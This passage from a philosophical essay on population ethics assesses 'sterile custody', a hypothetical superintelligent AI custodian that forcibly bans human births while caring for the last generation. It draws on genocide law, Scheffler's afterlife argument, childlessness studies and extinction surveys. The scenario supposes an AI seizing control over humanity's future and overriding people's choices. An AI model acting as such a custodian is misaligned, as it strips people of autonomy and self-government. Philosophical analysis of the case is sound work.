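Genocide was harder to prove than a fall in births. The Uyghur Tribunal was advised that genocide requires an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically, though not an actual fall in births. Judges can infer that intent from conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The tribunal found no evidence of mass killing and did not think that the torture, the living conditions or the removal of children established genocide. It relied instead on the policy of "optimising" Xinjiang's population by reducing Uyghur births. It concluded beyond reasonable doubt that China's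 leaders meant to make the Uyghur population smaller, and so to destroy part of it.

The step from "smaller" to "destroy" is the most doubtful part of this reasoning. A government might want to slow a minority's growth in order to control or assimilate it. That would be a serious abuse, but not an attempt to destroy the group. The panel recognised that its finding might seem close to lawful population policy, and said it would have preferred not to make it. China did not take part in the proceedings and rejected the result. According to The Journal (2021), an Irish news site, China's foreign ministry called the hearings "a political farce" and said the Tribunal had no legal qualifications or credibility.

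An official court has since applied Article II(d). In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, another mostly Muslim minority. Radhakrishnan and Grey's *Genocide by Preventing Births* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in which an international court found genocide through measures intended to prevent births.

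The ruling carries far more legal authority than the Uyghur judgment, but it is a less useful comparison for sterile custody because Myanmar's forces also killed Rohingya on a large scale. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* gives the court's minimum estimate as 10,000 deaths. Even with thousands dead, the judges disagreed about intent to destroy. The vote on genocide was nine to six, and the dissenters thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain what Myanmar did.

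### Members, groups and the unborn

If preventing births can be genocide, the law must be protecting someone or something, which could be the people prevented from having children, the group they belong to, or the children who would have been born.

A presentist can fully accept the protection of existing people. Forced sterilisation and abortion injure women who are alive now, and Article II(b) of the Convention separately covers serious bodily or mental harm. *Going Beyond Sexual Violence* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues for using that provision too, partly because reproductive violence does harm beyond preventing births.

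Johari (2026), in *Forced Pregnancy and the Perpetrator's Theory of Descent*, makes a similar point about the opposite abuse, since forced pregnancy causes a birth and forced sterilisation prevents one. In the case of the Ugandan rebel commander Dominic Ongwen, judges at the International Criminal Court held that forced pregnancy is wrong because it violates the woman's reproductive autonomy. If forced sterilisation is wrong for the same reason, that reason cannot depend on whether there are more births or fewer. A strict presentist can therefore condemn both without giving any weight to the children.

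But Johari doesn't think autonomy explains all of Article II(d). Under that provision, the harm of suppressing births is that it stops the group from renewing itself. The Uyghur Tribunal likewise held that the Convention concerned the survival of groups, not of individuals. Minakov (2026), in *Rethinking the Protected Object of Genocide*, traces a broader version of this idea to Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide". Lemkin was concerned with a people's "national pattern", which includes the culture that one generation passes to the next.

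A presentist can accept some of this. Living Uyghurs may care deeply that their language and religion survive them, and a policy that prevents this harms them. But if the group's survival matters even when none of its members care about it, its value is impersonal. A presentist could add such a value to a theory of well-being, but would then have to admit that sterile custody is bad in a way that doesn't depend on how the living fare. The custodian ends every people at once, so this additional badness might be large.

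A presentist cannot easily avoid this by treating the group itself as a victim. The Uyghur people and humanity both exist today, so a presentist could try to count what either would lose by dying out. But a group has no experiences of its own, and it is hard to say what it loses beyond what its members lose, unless the loss includes the good lives of members who would have come later. Counting those lives would give weight to future people, which presentism does not allow.

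The Uyghur Tribunal came closest to protecting the unborn when it had to say which part of the Uyghur people China intended to destroy. Because most of the people affected were still alive, the panel identified the "unborn" part of the group, meaning the difference between the likely future number of Uyghurs and the number there would have been without the policy. It judged this part large enough for a finding of genocide.

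A strict presentist cannot treat those missing people as victims. She could accept the calculation as a measure of how much damage China meant to do to the existing group, much as a fall in future income can measure a worker's injury. That reading is possible, but the panel described the unborn as the part of the group that the policy destroys. If the panel was right, Article II(d) protects, in part, something to which a strict presentist gives no weight.

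It is less clear how much this counts against presentism. The Convention lists preventing births alongside killing, but it does not state that the two are equally bad. Its drafters were also thinking of governments that persecute minorities, whereas the custodian treats everyone alike. The law shows that many people regard forcibly ending a group as a distinct wrong, even when its members survive, but it gives no way to weigh a million people never born against a million deaths.

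### Taking the case apart

Removing the ban's effects on the living one at a time can show how much of its badness depends on them.

The first stage removes the force by supposing that a natural virus makes everyone infertile, and that nobody caused it or can cure it. The second also removes the thwarted wishes by supposing that nobody alive wanted children or cared whether humanity continued, and that nobody had manipulated them into these attitudes. They might still grieve as schools closed and the last children grew up. The third stage removes the grief too, so that everyone lives contentedly to the end. The table shows what is still bad at each stage according to each theory.

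| Stage | Strict presentism | Contractualism | Valuing humanity or its peoples for their own sake | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The custodian's ban | Thwarted wishes and grief | Violated autonomy and trauma | The end of every people | Missing lives, thwarted wishes and grief |
| Without force | Thwarted wishes and grief | Nothing, as nobody does wrong | The end of every people | Missing lives, thwarted wishes and grief |
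| Without thwarted wishes | Grief | Nothing | The end of every people | Missing lives and grief |
| Without grief | Nothing | Nothing | The end of every people | Missing lives |

(The entries assume that thwarted wishes can make a life worse even if the person feels no distress. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter would count only the distress.)

The last stage is close to Voluntary Extinction, except that nobody chooses it and the living gain nothing from it. A reader who still finds it terrible has some reason to doubt strict presentism. But readers usually want humanity to continue, and that wish is difficult to set aside while imagining people who lack it. The test can also mislead in the other direction, since humanity's future may be valuable partly because people care about it, and removing their wishes would then remove some of that value.

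With those cautions, the test roughly measures how much weight someone gives future people. Suppose again that thwarted wishes and grief are as bad for the living as losing a tenth of their remaining years, and leave aside the wrong of the ban and the loss of self-government. If half of the outcome's badness remains at the last stage, the loss of the future is also as bad as losing a tenth of those years. With Sagan's figures, that implies a weight of about 1 in 1.5 million, and sterile custody averts about 82 percent of the badness of extinction. If nine-tenths remains, the weight is about 1 in 170,000, and sterile custody still averts about 47 percent.

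Sterile custody would avert less than 10 percent only if about 99 percent of the badness remained once force, thwarted wishes and grief were gone. Few people could tell from their own reactions whether the right figure was 90 percent or 99 percent.

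## What the last generation itself would lose

Strict presentists rank sterile custody a little below fertile custody, and the size of the gap depends on how much the ban harms people already alive. The best-known picture of such lives is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, more than 25 years after the last recorded human birth. Once people accept that the infertility is permanent, suicides rise, and most of the living fall into what James calls *ennui universel*, a mixture of listlessness, depression and vague illness. Britain's authoritarian government promises freedom from fear, want and boredom, but struggles to prevent boredom. People lose interest even in sex, so the government opens pornography shops to revive their interest in case fertility returns.

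In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses James's story to argue that much of what we value depends on other people living on after we die, which is what he means by the "afterlife". He starts with a different case, in which an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Most people would be dismayed, but the asteroid would also kill everyone you love, and horror at their deaths can hide any other reaction. In James's world infertility shortens nobody's life, so the dismay that remains must have something to do with the missing generations. In the earlier formula, the asteroid reduces L, the life-years that existing people have left, whereas infertility leaves L unchanged and increases only d, the harm of childlessness to the living.

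Scheffler predicts that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He notes that everyone now alive will die before very long and that people don't treat this as a catastrophe, but they would treat universal infertility as one, even though it would shorten no one's life. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

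Scheffler compares infertility with death at the normal time, not with death today, so his comparison does not show that d is larger than L. A woman of forty could be far more upset by the ban than by the knowledge that she will die at eighty, and still much prefer living forty more years in an infertile world to dying now.

To estimate d, a presentist has to know what the dismay consists of. The ban could take four things from living people: the children they want, the company of young people, the purpose of some of their projects, and the workers who would have supported them in old age.

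### Projects that lose their point

Cancer research is Scheffler's main example of a project that would suffer. A cure may be decades away, and most of its benefits would go to people not yet born. Artists may write or compose with a later audience in mind, and people who work for a nation or a tradition usually want it to outlast them. More tentatively, he follows James in suggesting that even music, nature and good food might appeal less, because we may see these pleasures as parts of a life within a longer human history. He exempts relief from severe pain and expects friendship to remain important.

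Some of these projects, such as curing cancer or making buildings safe in earthquakes, would lose their point even under a custody that allowed births, because a superintelligent AI would not need human help with them. If researchers feel useless because the custodian does their work better, that loss comes from custody itself and would be the same if births continued. The ban on births adds to the loss mainly where people's own part still matters, as when they pass on a language, a faith or a family business.

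Critics doubt that the damage would spread much further. Susan Wolf, one of the philosophers whose replies were published with the lectures in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), accepts that news of humanity's end would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". She discusses Alvy Singer, the schoolboy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have had a point if the end were only about eighty years away, but Wolf thinks he would still have had time to do something useful with his education.

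Harry Frankfurt, another contributor to *Death and the Afterlife*, suggests that our desire for the species to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. This might make the desire less noble, but people wouldn't find it any easier to have the desire frustrated. Parental love has an evolutionary explanation too, and that doesn't make losing a child less terrible.

Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already argued against this kind of gloom. He imagines a father who learns that humanity will end in two weeks and says there is no point in helping his daughter, who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. The people around him would be disgusted and would pull the girl out. Scheffler can agree, since he exempts severe pain, but Trisel also argues that our lives as a whole would be pointless only if all our efforts were for future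 people, and most are not. People graduate, marry, pursue careers and travel, and he doubts that someone who delivers the mail or cares for hospital patients needs to leave a trace that lasts thousands of years.

This is a good reply to the claim that everything would become pointless. It is less helpful with family goals, because raising a child and watching a grandchild start school both fit within one lifetime, yet the ban rules them out for anyone who has not had children. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that what matters is our attachment to humanity's future rather than our contribution to it. If so, the mail carrier might lose something as well, because someone whose work does nothing for posterity may still be attached to humanity's future.

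Timmerman makes the most detailed case for optimism in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. He argues that people could replace the lost projects with others that are just as meaningful. In his analogy, the Griswold family spends years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they can see it. They are right to lament this, but they fill the trip with bicycle tours and palaces and have a better holiday than the one they planned. In the same way, people could reasonably mourn the end of humanity even if their own lives went no worse overall. A presentist who adds up well-being would then have nothing to count under d.

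What people would lose may be harder to replace than the analogy suggests. The Griswolds can visit many other attractions instead of the museum, but someone who has built her life around having children may find nothing comparable. Timmerman recognises this and expects many people to suffer immensely at first. He points out that people who want to be parents may have chosen jobs, homes and partners with children in mind. He also mentions teachers, youth coaches, paediatricians and others whose work would end once the last children grew up.

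Timmerman and Wolf mostly ask how people *ought* to react, and Scheffler mostly asks how they *would*. Scheffler's question matters more for the size of d, because despair makes a life worse even if it rests on a mistake. But if it does, people have a better chance of getting over it, and a patient custodian could help them.

A custodian could also drug them. Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. He expects people to prefer the real future because they think their activities need one in order to matter. He finds it hard to deny that cancer research does, but is less sure about intellectual work. On a theory of well-being that counts only feelings, the drug would remove most of d. If lives also go better when people's projects really succeed, the drug would hide part of the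 loss without reducing it.

### Growing old with no younger workers

Infertility would also leave the youngest people to grow old with nobody to produce food, run hospitals or care for them. Scheffler considers the objection that this selfish worry explains all the horror at infertility. The young might stop supporting their elders if nobody was going to support them in their own old age, and the harm would spread up through every living generation. In James's novel, the state organises mass drownings of old people, which it calls the Quietus.

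David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but he takes this problem seriously. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he considers a phased extinction, in which people have fewer and fewer children over some generations, so that the last generation, with nobody to support it, is smaller.

If each couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and births would fall from 130 million a year to about 130,000 after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. About a thousandth as many people would then face old age without younger workers as if births stopped now. But on Benatar's view, coming into existence harms everyone who is born, and this phased extinction would create nearly four billion new people. He can therefore accept it only if it spares other people enough suffering to justify that harm. A strict presentist would favour it more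 readily, because it gives people now alive both children and carers, and on that view later generations don't count.

A competent custodian makes phasing largely unnecessary because it can produce food, maintain the power supply and provide nursing for as long as anyone needs them. Scheffler similarly supposes that well-programmed robots could look after the last generation, but he finds it unbelievable that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. If he is right, a custodian could solve the practical problem without relieving most of the dismay.

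The last few people alive could be very lonely, and good machines might not satisfy those who want human company. But at roughly today's death rates, only about 4 percent of the total remaining years of people now alive would come after the youngest of them turned 70. Even if those years were worthless, d would rise by only 4 percent of L.

### The children people want

Many people want children, and many already don't have the children they want. The United Nations Population Fund's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) summarises its survey of some 14,000 people in 14 countries. Most wanted two or more children. Nearly a quarter had at some point wanted a child but felt unable to have one, often because of money or health. About one in five did not expect to have the number they wanted. People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025) breaks down this last figure for adults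 of reproductive age, with 11 percent expecting fewer children than they wanted and 7 percent expecting more.

Under the ban, the 11 percent would grow to include everyone who still wants a child. Most of them would be young, and people under 30 have roughly two-thirds of the world's remaining life-years, though they are only about half of its population. The loss of wanted children would therefore affect a large part of L, but it would barely affect people who have already raised their families.

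It is hard to say how much being unable to have children would hurt the last generation, but studies of people who could not have children give some indication. *Outcome of Assisted Reproductive Technology (ART) and Subsequent Self-Reported Life Satisfaction* reports on a questionnaire posted to 987 women who had undergone fertility treatment, of whom 505 took part. Women whose treatment had failed were less satisfied with life than those who had given birth, most clearly in the first three years after treatment. Among women treated six to nine years earlier, the difference had disappeared.

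This suggests that people adapt within a decade, but the study's design makes that uncertain. The researchers compared different women at different times after treatment rather than following the same women over time. Those who were still suffering may also have been less willing to reply. Women who had a child in some other way, before or after the failed treatment, were as satisfied as the successfully treated women even in the early years. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore come from women who eventually became mothers, which nobody could do under the ban.

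A survey of 944 adults in *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* gives a rough idea of how much less satisfied people are when they cannot have the children they wanted. Parents had an average life-satisfaction score of 4.51, people who did not want children scored 4.09, and people who had wanted children but could not have them scored 3.87, about 14 percent below the parents. Adjusting for age, education, relationship status and other differences reduced that 14 percent gap to 0.4 points, or about 9 percent of the parents' score. The difference between people who could not have children and people who did not want them was small enough to be due to chance.

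These percentages are only a loose guide to d. Someone whose score is 9 percent lower has not necessarily lost 9 percent of what makes life worth living. Adjusting for relationship status could also hide some of the harm if infertility breaks up couples.

German research finds even less difference. *Kids or no kids?* (Buchinger, Wahring and colleagues, 2024) matched adults with and without children who were otherwise similar and compared their well-being as they aged. Humboldt University of Berlin's press release on the results, *Long-term psychological study*, reports that the two groups were equally satisfied across almost the whole lifespan. But women who regarded children as a central goal had worse mental health through most of their lives than women who did not, according to a version of the release from the Berlin science park Adlershof.

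A later study, *How a Mismatch Between Actual and Desired Fertility Relates to Well-Being* (Buchinger, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), compared the number of children people had with the number they wanted, in a sample of 23,843 people aged 18 to 100. According to PsyPost's *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness*, having no children was not associated with lower happiness, but having more children than they wanted was. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show how anyone's happiness changed after they gave up hope of a child.

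Children might matter more in old age, when people have fewer other sources of company. *Domain-specific life satisfaction among older adults with and without children* covers 1,978 people aged about 70. Among parents, 43.2 percent were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 37.5 percent of people without children. Parents were much more likely to be married (70.9 against 48.7 percent), which could explain some or all of the gap.

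### A world with nobody young in it

The people in studies of childlessness have all lived in a world full of children. A woman whose fertility treatment fails may become a devoted aunt, teach, adopt, or enjoy the noise from the school across the road. If she works for a cause, she can expect younger people to take it up after her. Under the ban she would lose all of this over a few decades. The studies can measure the effects of missing out on parenthood, but not the effects when everyone misses out and no young people remain.

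There would still be minors for the first 18 years, though fewer each year, and maternity wards, nurseries and primary schools would close one after another. After about 50 years nobody would be under 50. In James's novel, women push dolls around in prams. Between half and three-fifths of L, the remaining life-years, would come after the youngest person had grown up, and any harm from living without children would affect those years.

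People may also cope better under the ban than the studies suggest. A childless woman today may watch her friends become absorbed in their families, or face relatives who ask when it will be her turn. She may blame herself or her partner. If nobody could have children, these sources of unhappiness would fade. The Humboldt researchers think that how easily people let go of the goal of having children depends partly on social norms, and on whether society offers attractive and accepted alternatives. A custodian with enormous resources could offer many such alternatives.

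People who grow up under the ban might find it easier still, since they would never have expected anything else. This matters because children under ten have about a quarter of all remaining life-years. Scheffler doubts that it would be easier for them. He thinks it at least as likely that they would never develop the confidence in the value of their activities that older people would lose. No generation has ever grown up as the last, so neither he nor his critics have any data on this.

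### How large the cost could be

Combining the four losses gives a rough estimate of d. Only the assumption about wanted children is supported by measurements, and that evidence is indirect.

| Loss | Assumption | Cost as a share of L |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted children | Four-fifths of people under 30 want children, and missing out makes their lives 10 percent worse | 5% |
| The company of the young | Life is 10 percent worse once everyone has grown up | 6% |
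| Projects that lose their point | Everyone's life is 10 percent worse | 10% |
| Younger workers | The custodian does the work, but company is poor at the very end | 1% |

The total is about 22 percent. It may be too high because the losses overlap. For a teacher, missing children and finding her work pointless may be the same loss, counted twice. The total may also be too low, because each loss could make the others harder to bear. Someone who cannot have children today can find consolation in her career, but she would find less in it if the career had become pointless too.

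If the ban on births lowers the value of remaining life by 10 percent, sterile custody keeps 90 percent of what strict presentism counts. The loss is equivalent to each person losing four of their 40 remaining years. At 30 percent, custody keeps 70 percent and the loss is equivalent to 12 years each. At 60 percent, it keeps 40 percent and the loss is equivalent to 24 years each. These figures leave out the loss of self-government and the separate wrong of forcing the ban on people.

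Readers can try to estimate their own figure by asking how many years they would give up to spend the rest of their lives in a world where births continued. Their answers are likely to be too high, because under strict presentism the figure should include only how much worse the ban would make their own lives. A person might give up ten years for the sake of future children, just as she might risk her life for a stranger, without thinking that her own life would otherwise be that much worse.

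The evidence best fits a loss of 10 to 30 percent. Studies of childlessness alone suggest a loss at or below the bottom of this range, and the rest is an allowance for effects that nobody has been able to study. "Nearly as good" is a fair description of a 10 percent loss but a generous one of a 30 percent loss.

A loss of 60 percent would require something close to James's world, where even food, music and sex stop being enjoyable and people never recover. This is possible, but the main support for it is a novel in which much of the world has also fallen into anarchy, and a competent custodian would prevent that. Sterile custody remains closer in value to fertile custody than to immediate killing as long as the loss is below half. For sterile custody to be as bad as immediate killing, the ban on births would have to make the remaining lives of 8.3 billion people worth nothing on balance.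 Even Scheffler doesn't predict that, since he expects friendship to survive.

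## What people say when asked about universal infertility

The argument from Voluntary Extinction depends on a few philosophers' intuition that humanity's end would be terrible even if it left nobody worse off. Psychologists have asked larger groups about extinction. In one experiment, some participants considered a catastrophe that makes people infertile without killing them.

### Infertility in place of death

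Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and everyone's death as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everyone dying. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

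Other participants were randomly assigned to answer the same questions about one of four other versions. In the first, the catastrophe left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children. In the second, it killed zebras. The third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members and have a long future. The fourth described that future as a very long utopia without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

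| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| People die, and survival leads to utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the British sample, replacing death with infertility doubled the share, a change far too large to be due to chance. The American share rose by only ten percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

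Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims, and going from no deaths to 80 percent of people dying adds four times as many victims as going from 80 to 100 percent. When people become infertile instead of dying, more participants notice that only the last step ends humanity. The zebra version supports this explanation. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras than when it was humans, presumably because each zebra's death mattered less to them.

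Even so, most participants in both countries did not find total infertility uniquely bad. Taken literally, their answers imply that sterilising the first four-fifths of humanity is worse than sterilising the last fifth and so ending the species. The total view implies the opposite, as long as the fertile fifth could rebuild the population.

A strict presentist should probably disagree with them too. A ban on births would cause the living a loss of roughly 22 percent, but only 5 points of that come from not having the children they want. They would largely avoid the rest while a fifth of humanity was still having children. Sterilising 80 percent of people would therefore cause a loss of about 4 points, and sterilising everyone else a further 18. This means the infertility question can't be used to tell a strict presentist from a believer in the total view. Many participants may have based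 their answer simply on 80 percent being more than 20 percent.

The version with deaths separates the two views better. In the earlier formula, the loss is 0.8L for the step to 80 percent and 0.2L + wF for the step from 80 to 100. These are equal when the lost future, wF, is worth 0.6L. Sterile custody then averts L/1.6L, or about 62 percent, of the badness of extinction, ignoring any harm that custody and childlessness do to the living. So the 77 percent of British participants who thought the step to 80 percent was greater seem committed to a figure above 62 percent. When the future was a utopia, 77 percent gave the opposite answer, which implies a figure below 62 percent.

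This is a lot to infer from a short survey. Someone who chooses the step to 80 percent may give future people no weight, expect the future to be short, or not have thought about the future at all. The last explanation is probably common, since in both countries a reminder a few sentences long more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that ordinary people's views on the subject may be "relatively unstable".

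The prompts weren't neutral, though, because the utopian version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone could regret that loss without caring about the people who would never be born. Among 28 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad with no prompt. They had presumably thought about the long-term future before, but people who already found extinction uniquely bad would also be more likely to choose that cause.

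None of these participants judged sterile custody. Each saw only one version, so nobody compared infertility with death, or a cared-for last generation with an ordinary future. The infertility version did not mention a custodian, and some participants may have imagined the last people starving in old age. It also lacked the reminder about the long term, so Schubert and colleagues did not test the combination closest to sterile custody, in which nobody dies early and participants have the lost future clearly in mind.

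### Extinction without suffering

More recent surveys asked simply whether extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next 100 years.

| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 7% | 25% |
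| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 7% | 27% |

The American participants gave the most support to three reasons: the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two are not clearly reasons to regret humanity's absence. Someone may care about progress because living people have devoted their lives to it. And a duty to protect future generations could be a duty to people who will exist anyway, without implying that it is good to create them.

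Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they judged extinction bad even without suffering. This result counts against the idea that only suffering makes extinction bad. It is weak evidence against presentism, because a painless extinction can still kill everyone, and most participants had assumed a catastrophe that would.

About a quarter of people said that extinction would be neither good nor bad, which is harder to explain. Strict presentism doesn't imply this if extinction means that everyone dies early. But some of these people may have pictured a gradual decline, since participants were about evenly divided on whether extinction would be sudden or slow.

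### Whether adding happy people makes the world better

Strict person-affecting views are neutral about creating happy people. Surveys have tested whether people share this neutrality more directly than they have tested attitudes to sterile custody. The economist Dean Spears asked people about a couple with two children who were considering a third. About 74 percent said the new child's very happy life would be an ethical reason to have the child. Only 13 to 15 percent gave answers that fit the asymmetry, the view that a miserable life is a reason against having a child but a happy life is irrelevant.

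Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these answers don't show what they seem to. A happy child might delight its parents and siblings. Learning that the child would be happy might also ease the couple's fear that it would suffer, which would be relevant to their decision without being a reason to create anyone. Participants had no good way to express that distinction, because they could only call a fact a reason for, a reason against or irrelevant. Aaron also points out that in Spears's other studies, which used a scale for quality of life, at most about 47 percent treated even the best possible life as a reason in favour.

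In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked a question that did not involve a family. 369 Americans imagined adding one person either to an empty world or to a world of ten billion people who were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.6 on average in the empty world and 4.7 in the full one. Contrary to the asymmetry, they judged that adding an extremely unhappy person made the world worse by about as much as adding an extremely happy one made it better.

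Using an empty world partly addresses Aaron's worry about side effects, because there is nobody else for the happy person to benefit. But the scores may overstate how much people value extra lives. In an earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

Caviola and colleagues also found that people value extra lives less as the population grows. Participants chose between pairs of equally happy civilisations, each lasting millions of years with plenty of room. They preferred 10,000 people at a time to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. On the total view, the larger population in each pair would be ten times as good. The pattern fits better with the idea that humanity's continued existence has a roughly fixed value, although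 some participants still worried about crowding. The researchers varied only how many people were alive at once, so their results don't show whether people value a longer future in proportion to its length.

Reinstein summarised two reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, and called the paper a strong start that needs replication in other countries and with other wordings. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, expected people's answers to depend heavily on which populations they could choose from. The other objected that an average of conflicting moral views may be a view nobody holds.

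In a later experiment, reported in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) gave 115 British adults a budget for improving the health of an existing group. In each of twelve rounds, participants could also create a second group and share the budget with it. A strict presentist has no reason to share, because anything spent on the new group is lost to people who already exist. Participants nevertheless created the second group in 55 percent of rounds, and all but six did so at least once.

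That is striking evidence against strict presentism as a description of what people think, but the sample was small and the task was artificial. People who see a button for creating a population may assume they are supposed to use it sometimes. Participants also created the second group more often when it could turn resources into health efficiently, so some may have been trying to get the most health from the budget without considering whether the new people's lives were a reason to create them.

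### How much weight the answers can bear

A majority can be wrong about ethics, and some of the answers in these surveys are hard to defend. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues described a world of a thousand people in terrible suffering. Participants tended to prefer adding another thousand people who would suffer terribly but slightly less, because this improved the average. The tendency weakened when the researchers told people to reflect. The researchers also warn against drawing ethical conclusions directly from such intuitions.

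People's stated priorities are no better a guide to the weight they give future lives. In Coleman and colleagues' 2024 survey, the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, but participants ranked reducing that risk sixth of eight social issues, behind law and order. A one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies would be an enormous problem even if only existing people counted, so indifference to future generations can't explain the low ranking.

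Surveys still matter when a philosopher offers an intuition as evidence. If nearly everyone who understood Voluntary Extinction found it terrible, strict presentists would need a good explanation of why that reaction is mistaken. Existing surveys don't show that people react this way, because researchers haven't put that case to participants, and answers to similar questions change when a few sentences are added. But the results also offer strict presentists little support, since most people don't seem to be neutral about creating happy lives.

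Participants who did better on a short test of reflectiveness, which requires resisting tempting wrong answers, were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought leads people to that view, but they call for more research. The result could also reflect differences in education or in what people had read.

### An experiment on sterile custody

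A direct test would describe three outcomes: custody that allows births, custody that allows none, and the immediate killing of everyone. It would then ask which is worse, going from the first to the second or from the second to the third. Anyone who chooses the first step considers custody without births closer to killing everyone than to letting humanity continue.

The researchers could measure this judgement with the earlier gamble, in which resisting the custodian either restores births or gets everyone killed. If someone would accept at most a 30 percent risk of everyone being killed, sterile custody is worth about 70 percent as much to them as fertile custody, on a scale where everyone being killed is worth zero. People who dislike risk would name a lower maximum, so the researchers should also ask about an ordinary medical gamble and adjust for the answer.

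The experiment should vary three features of the story:

- Humanity would otherwise last a century, a thousand years or ten million years.
- The living either want children and care about humanity's future, or do neither.
- The custodian imposes the infertility, or it has a natural cause that the custodian cannot cure.

With 200 people reading each of the twelve versions, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between those told that the living want children and those told that the living don't. A strict presentist's answers should not change with the length of humanity's future. On the total view, the loss should grow with every extra century. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake might care a great deal whether it continues, but much less about how long.

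Participants should rate the outcome separately from the custodian's conduct. They should also confirm they understand that nobody dies early and that the custodian cares for the last people in old age. The researchers should keep everyone who understands the story, however they rank the outcomes. In the British infertility version, about 17 percent gave an unexpected ranking and never got the second question, though some may have thought total infertility was no worse than partial infertility.

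Any reminders should be balanced. Some participants could read that a long future would be lost, others that the people who would have lived in it will never exist to miss it, and others both. Before showing participants the case, the researchers could also ask which general principles they accept. *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022) used a similar method with 600 people to study conflicts between principles and judgements about cases.

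Answers to the versions in which nobody alive wants children or cares about humanity's future would matter most for presentism. If participants still judged sterile custody nearly as bad as killing, and the gap narrowed the longer humanity would otherwise have lasted, harm to the living could not easily explain their judgement.

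## When an AI civilisation continues after the last human

Until now, nothing of value has followed the last death in sterile custody. But the custodian is a machine and can go on working after the last person in its care dies. Three versions of the case differ only in what it does next:

- *The lifeless planet*: the custodian shuts itself down and leaves nothing alive on Earth.
- *The archive*: machines without experiences look after humanity's libraries, recordings and museums, which nobody will ever visit.
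- *The AI civilisation*: the custodian creates a large population of conscious AIs, who have good lives for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted.

People now alive receive the same care in all three cases. No animals outlive them, so animal welfare can't affect the comparison. The custodian is assumed to have no experiences, because a conscious custodian would already exist at the time of the choice, and a presentist might have to count its interests too.

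### What the living might want to come next

Under strict presentism, the three versions are equally good or bad, because everyone whose interests count has died by the time the versions begin to differ. The same is true under the equivalence view, because humanity goes extinct in the same way in all three.

The three could still differ in how well they satisfy the wishes of people now alive. A composer may want later audiences, and a physicist may want someone to find the right theory even if she never learns what it is. AIs could satisfy both wishes. The living seemed to lose roughly 22 percent from the ban on births, including 10 percentage points because some of their projects became pointless. If the prospect of AI successors rescued half of those projects, the loss would fall to about 17 percent. The loss could also grow, because some people would hate the thought of machines inheriting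 the Earth.

A critic of proposals to delay AI doubts that most people care much about which species comes next. The critic imagines a choice between two endings. In one, everyone alive has another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. Most people would probably choose the first, as the critic expects, but the endings also differ in how they treat people now alive. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years and vary only who came afterwards.

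### How many AI lives would make up for the missing human ones

On the total view, a year of an AI's life counts for as much as an equally good year of a human's. Let A be the quality-adjusted life-years the AIs would live. Sterile custody followed by the AI civilisation is then worth L + A, compared with L + F for an ordinary future without such AIs. On Sagan's figures, A equals F if the AI population stays at five billion for ten million years and their lives are as good as ours, so sterile custody would then lose nothing.

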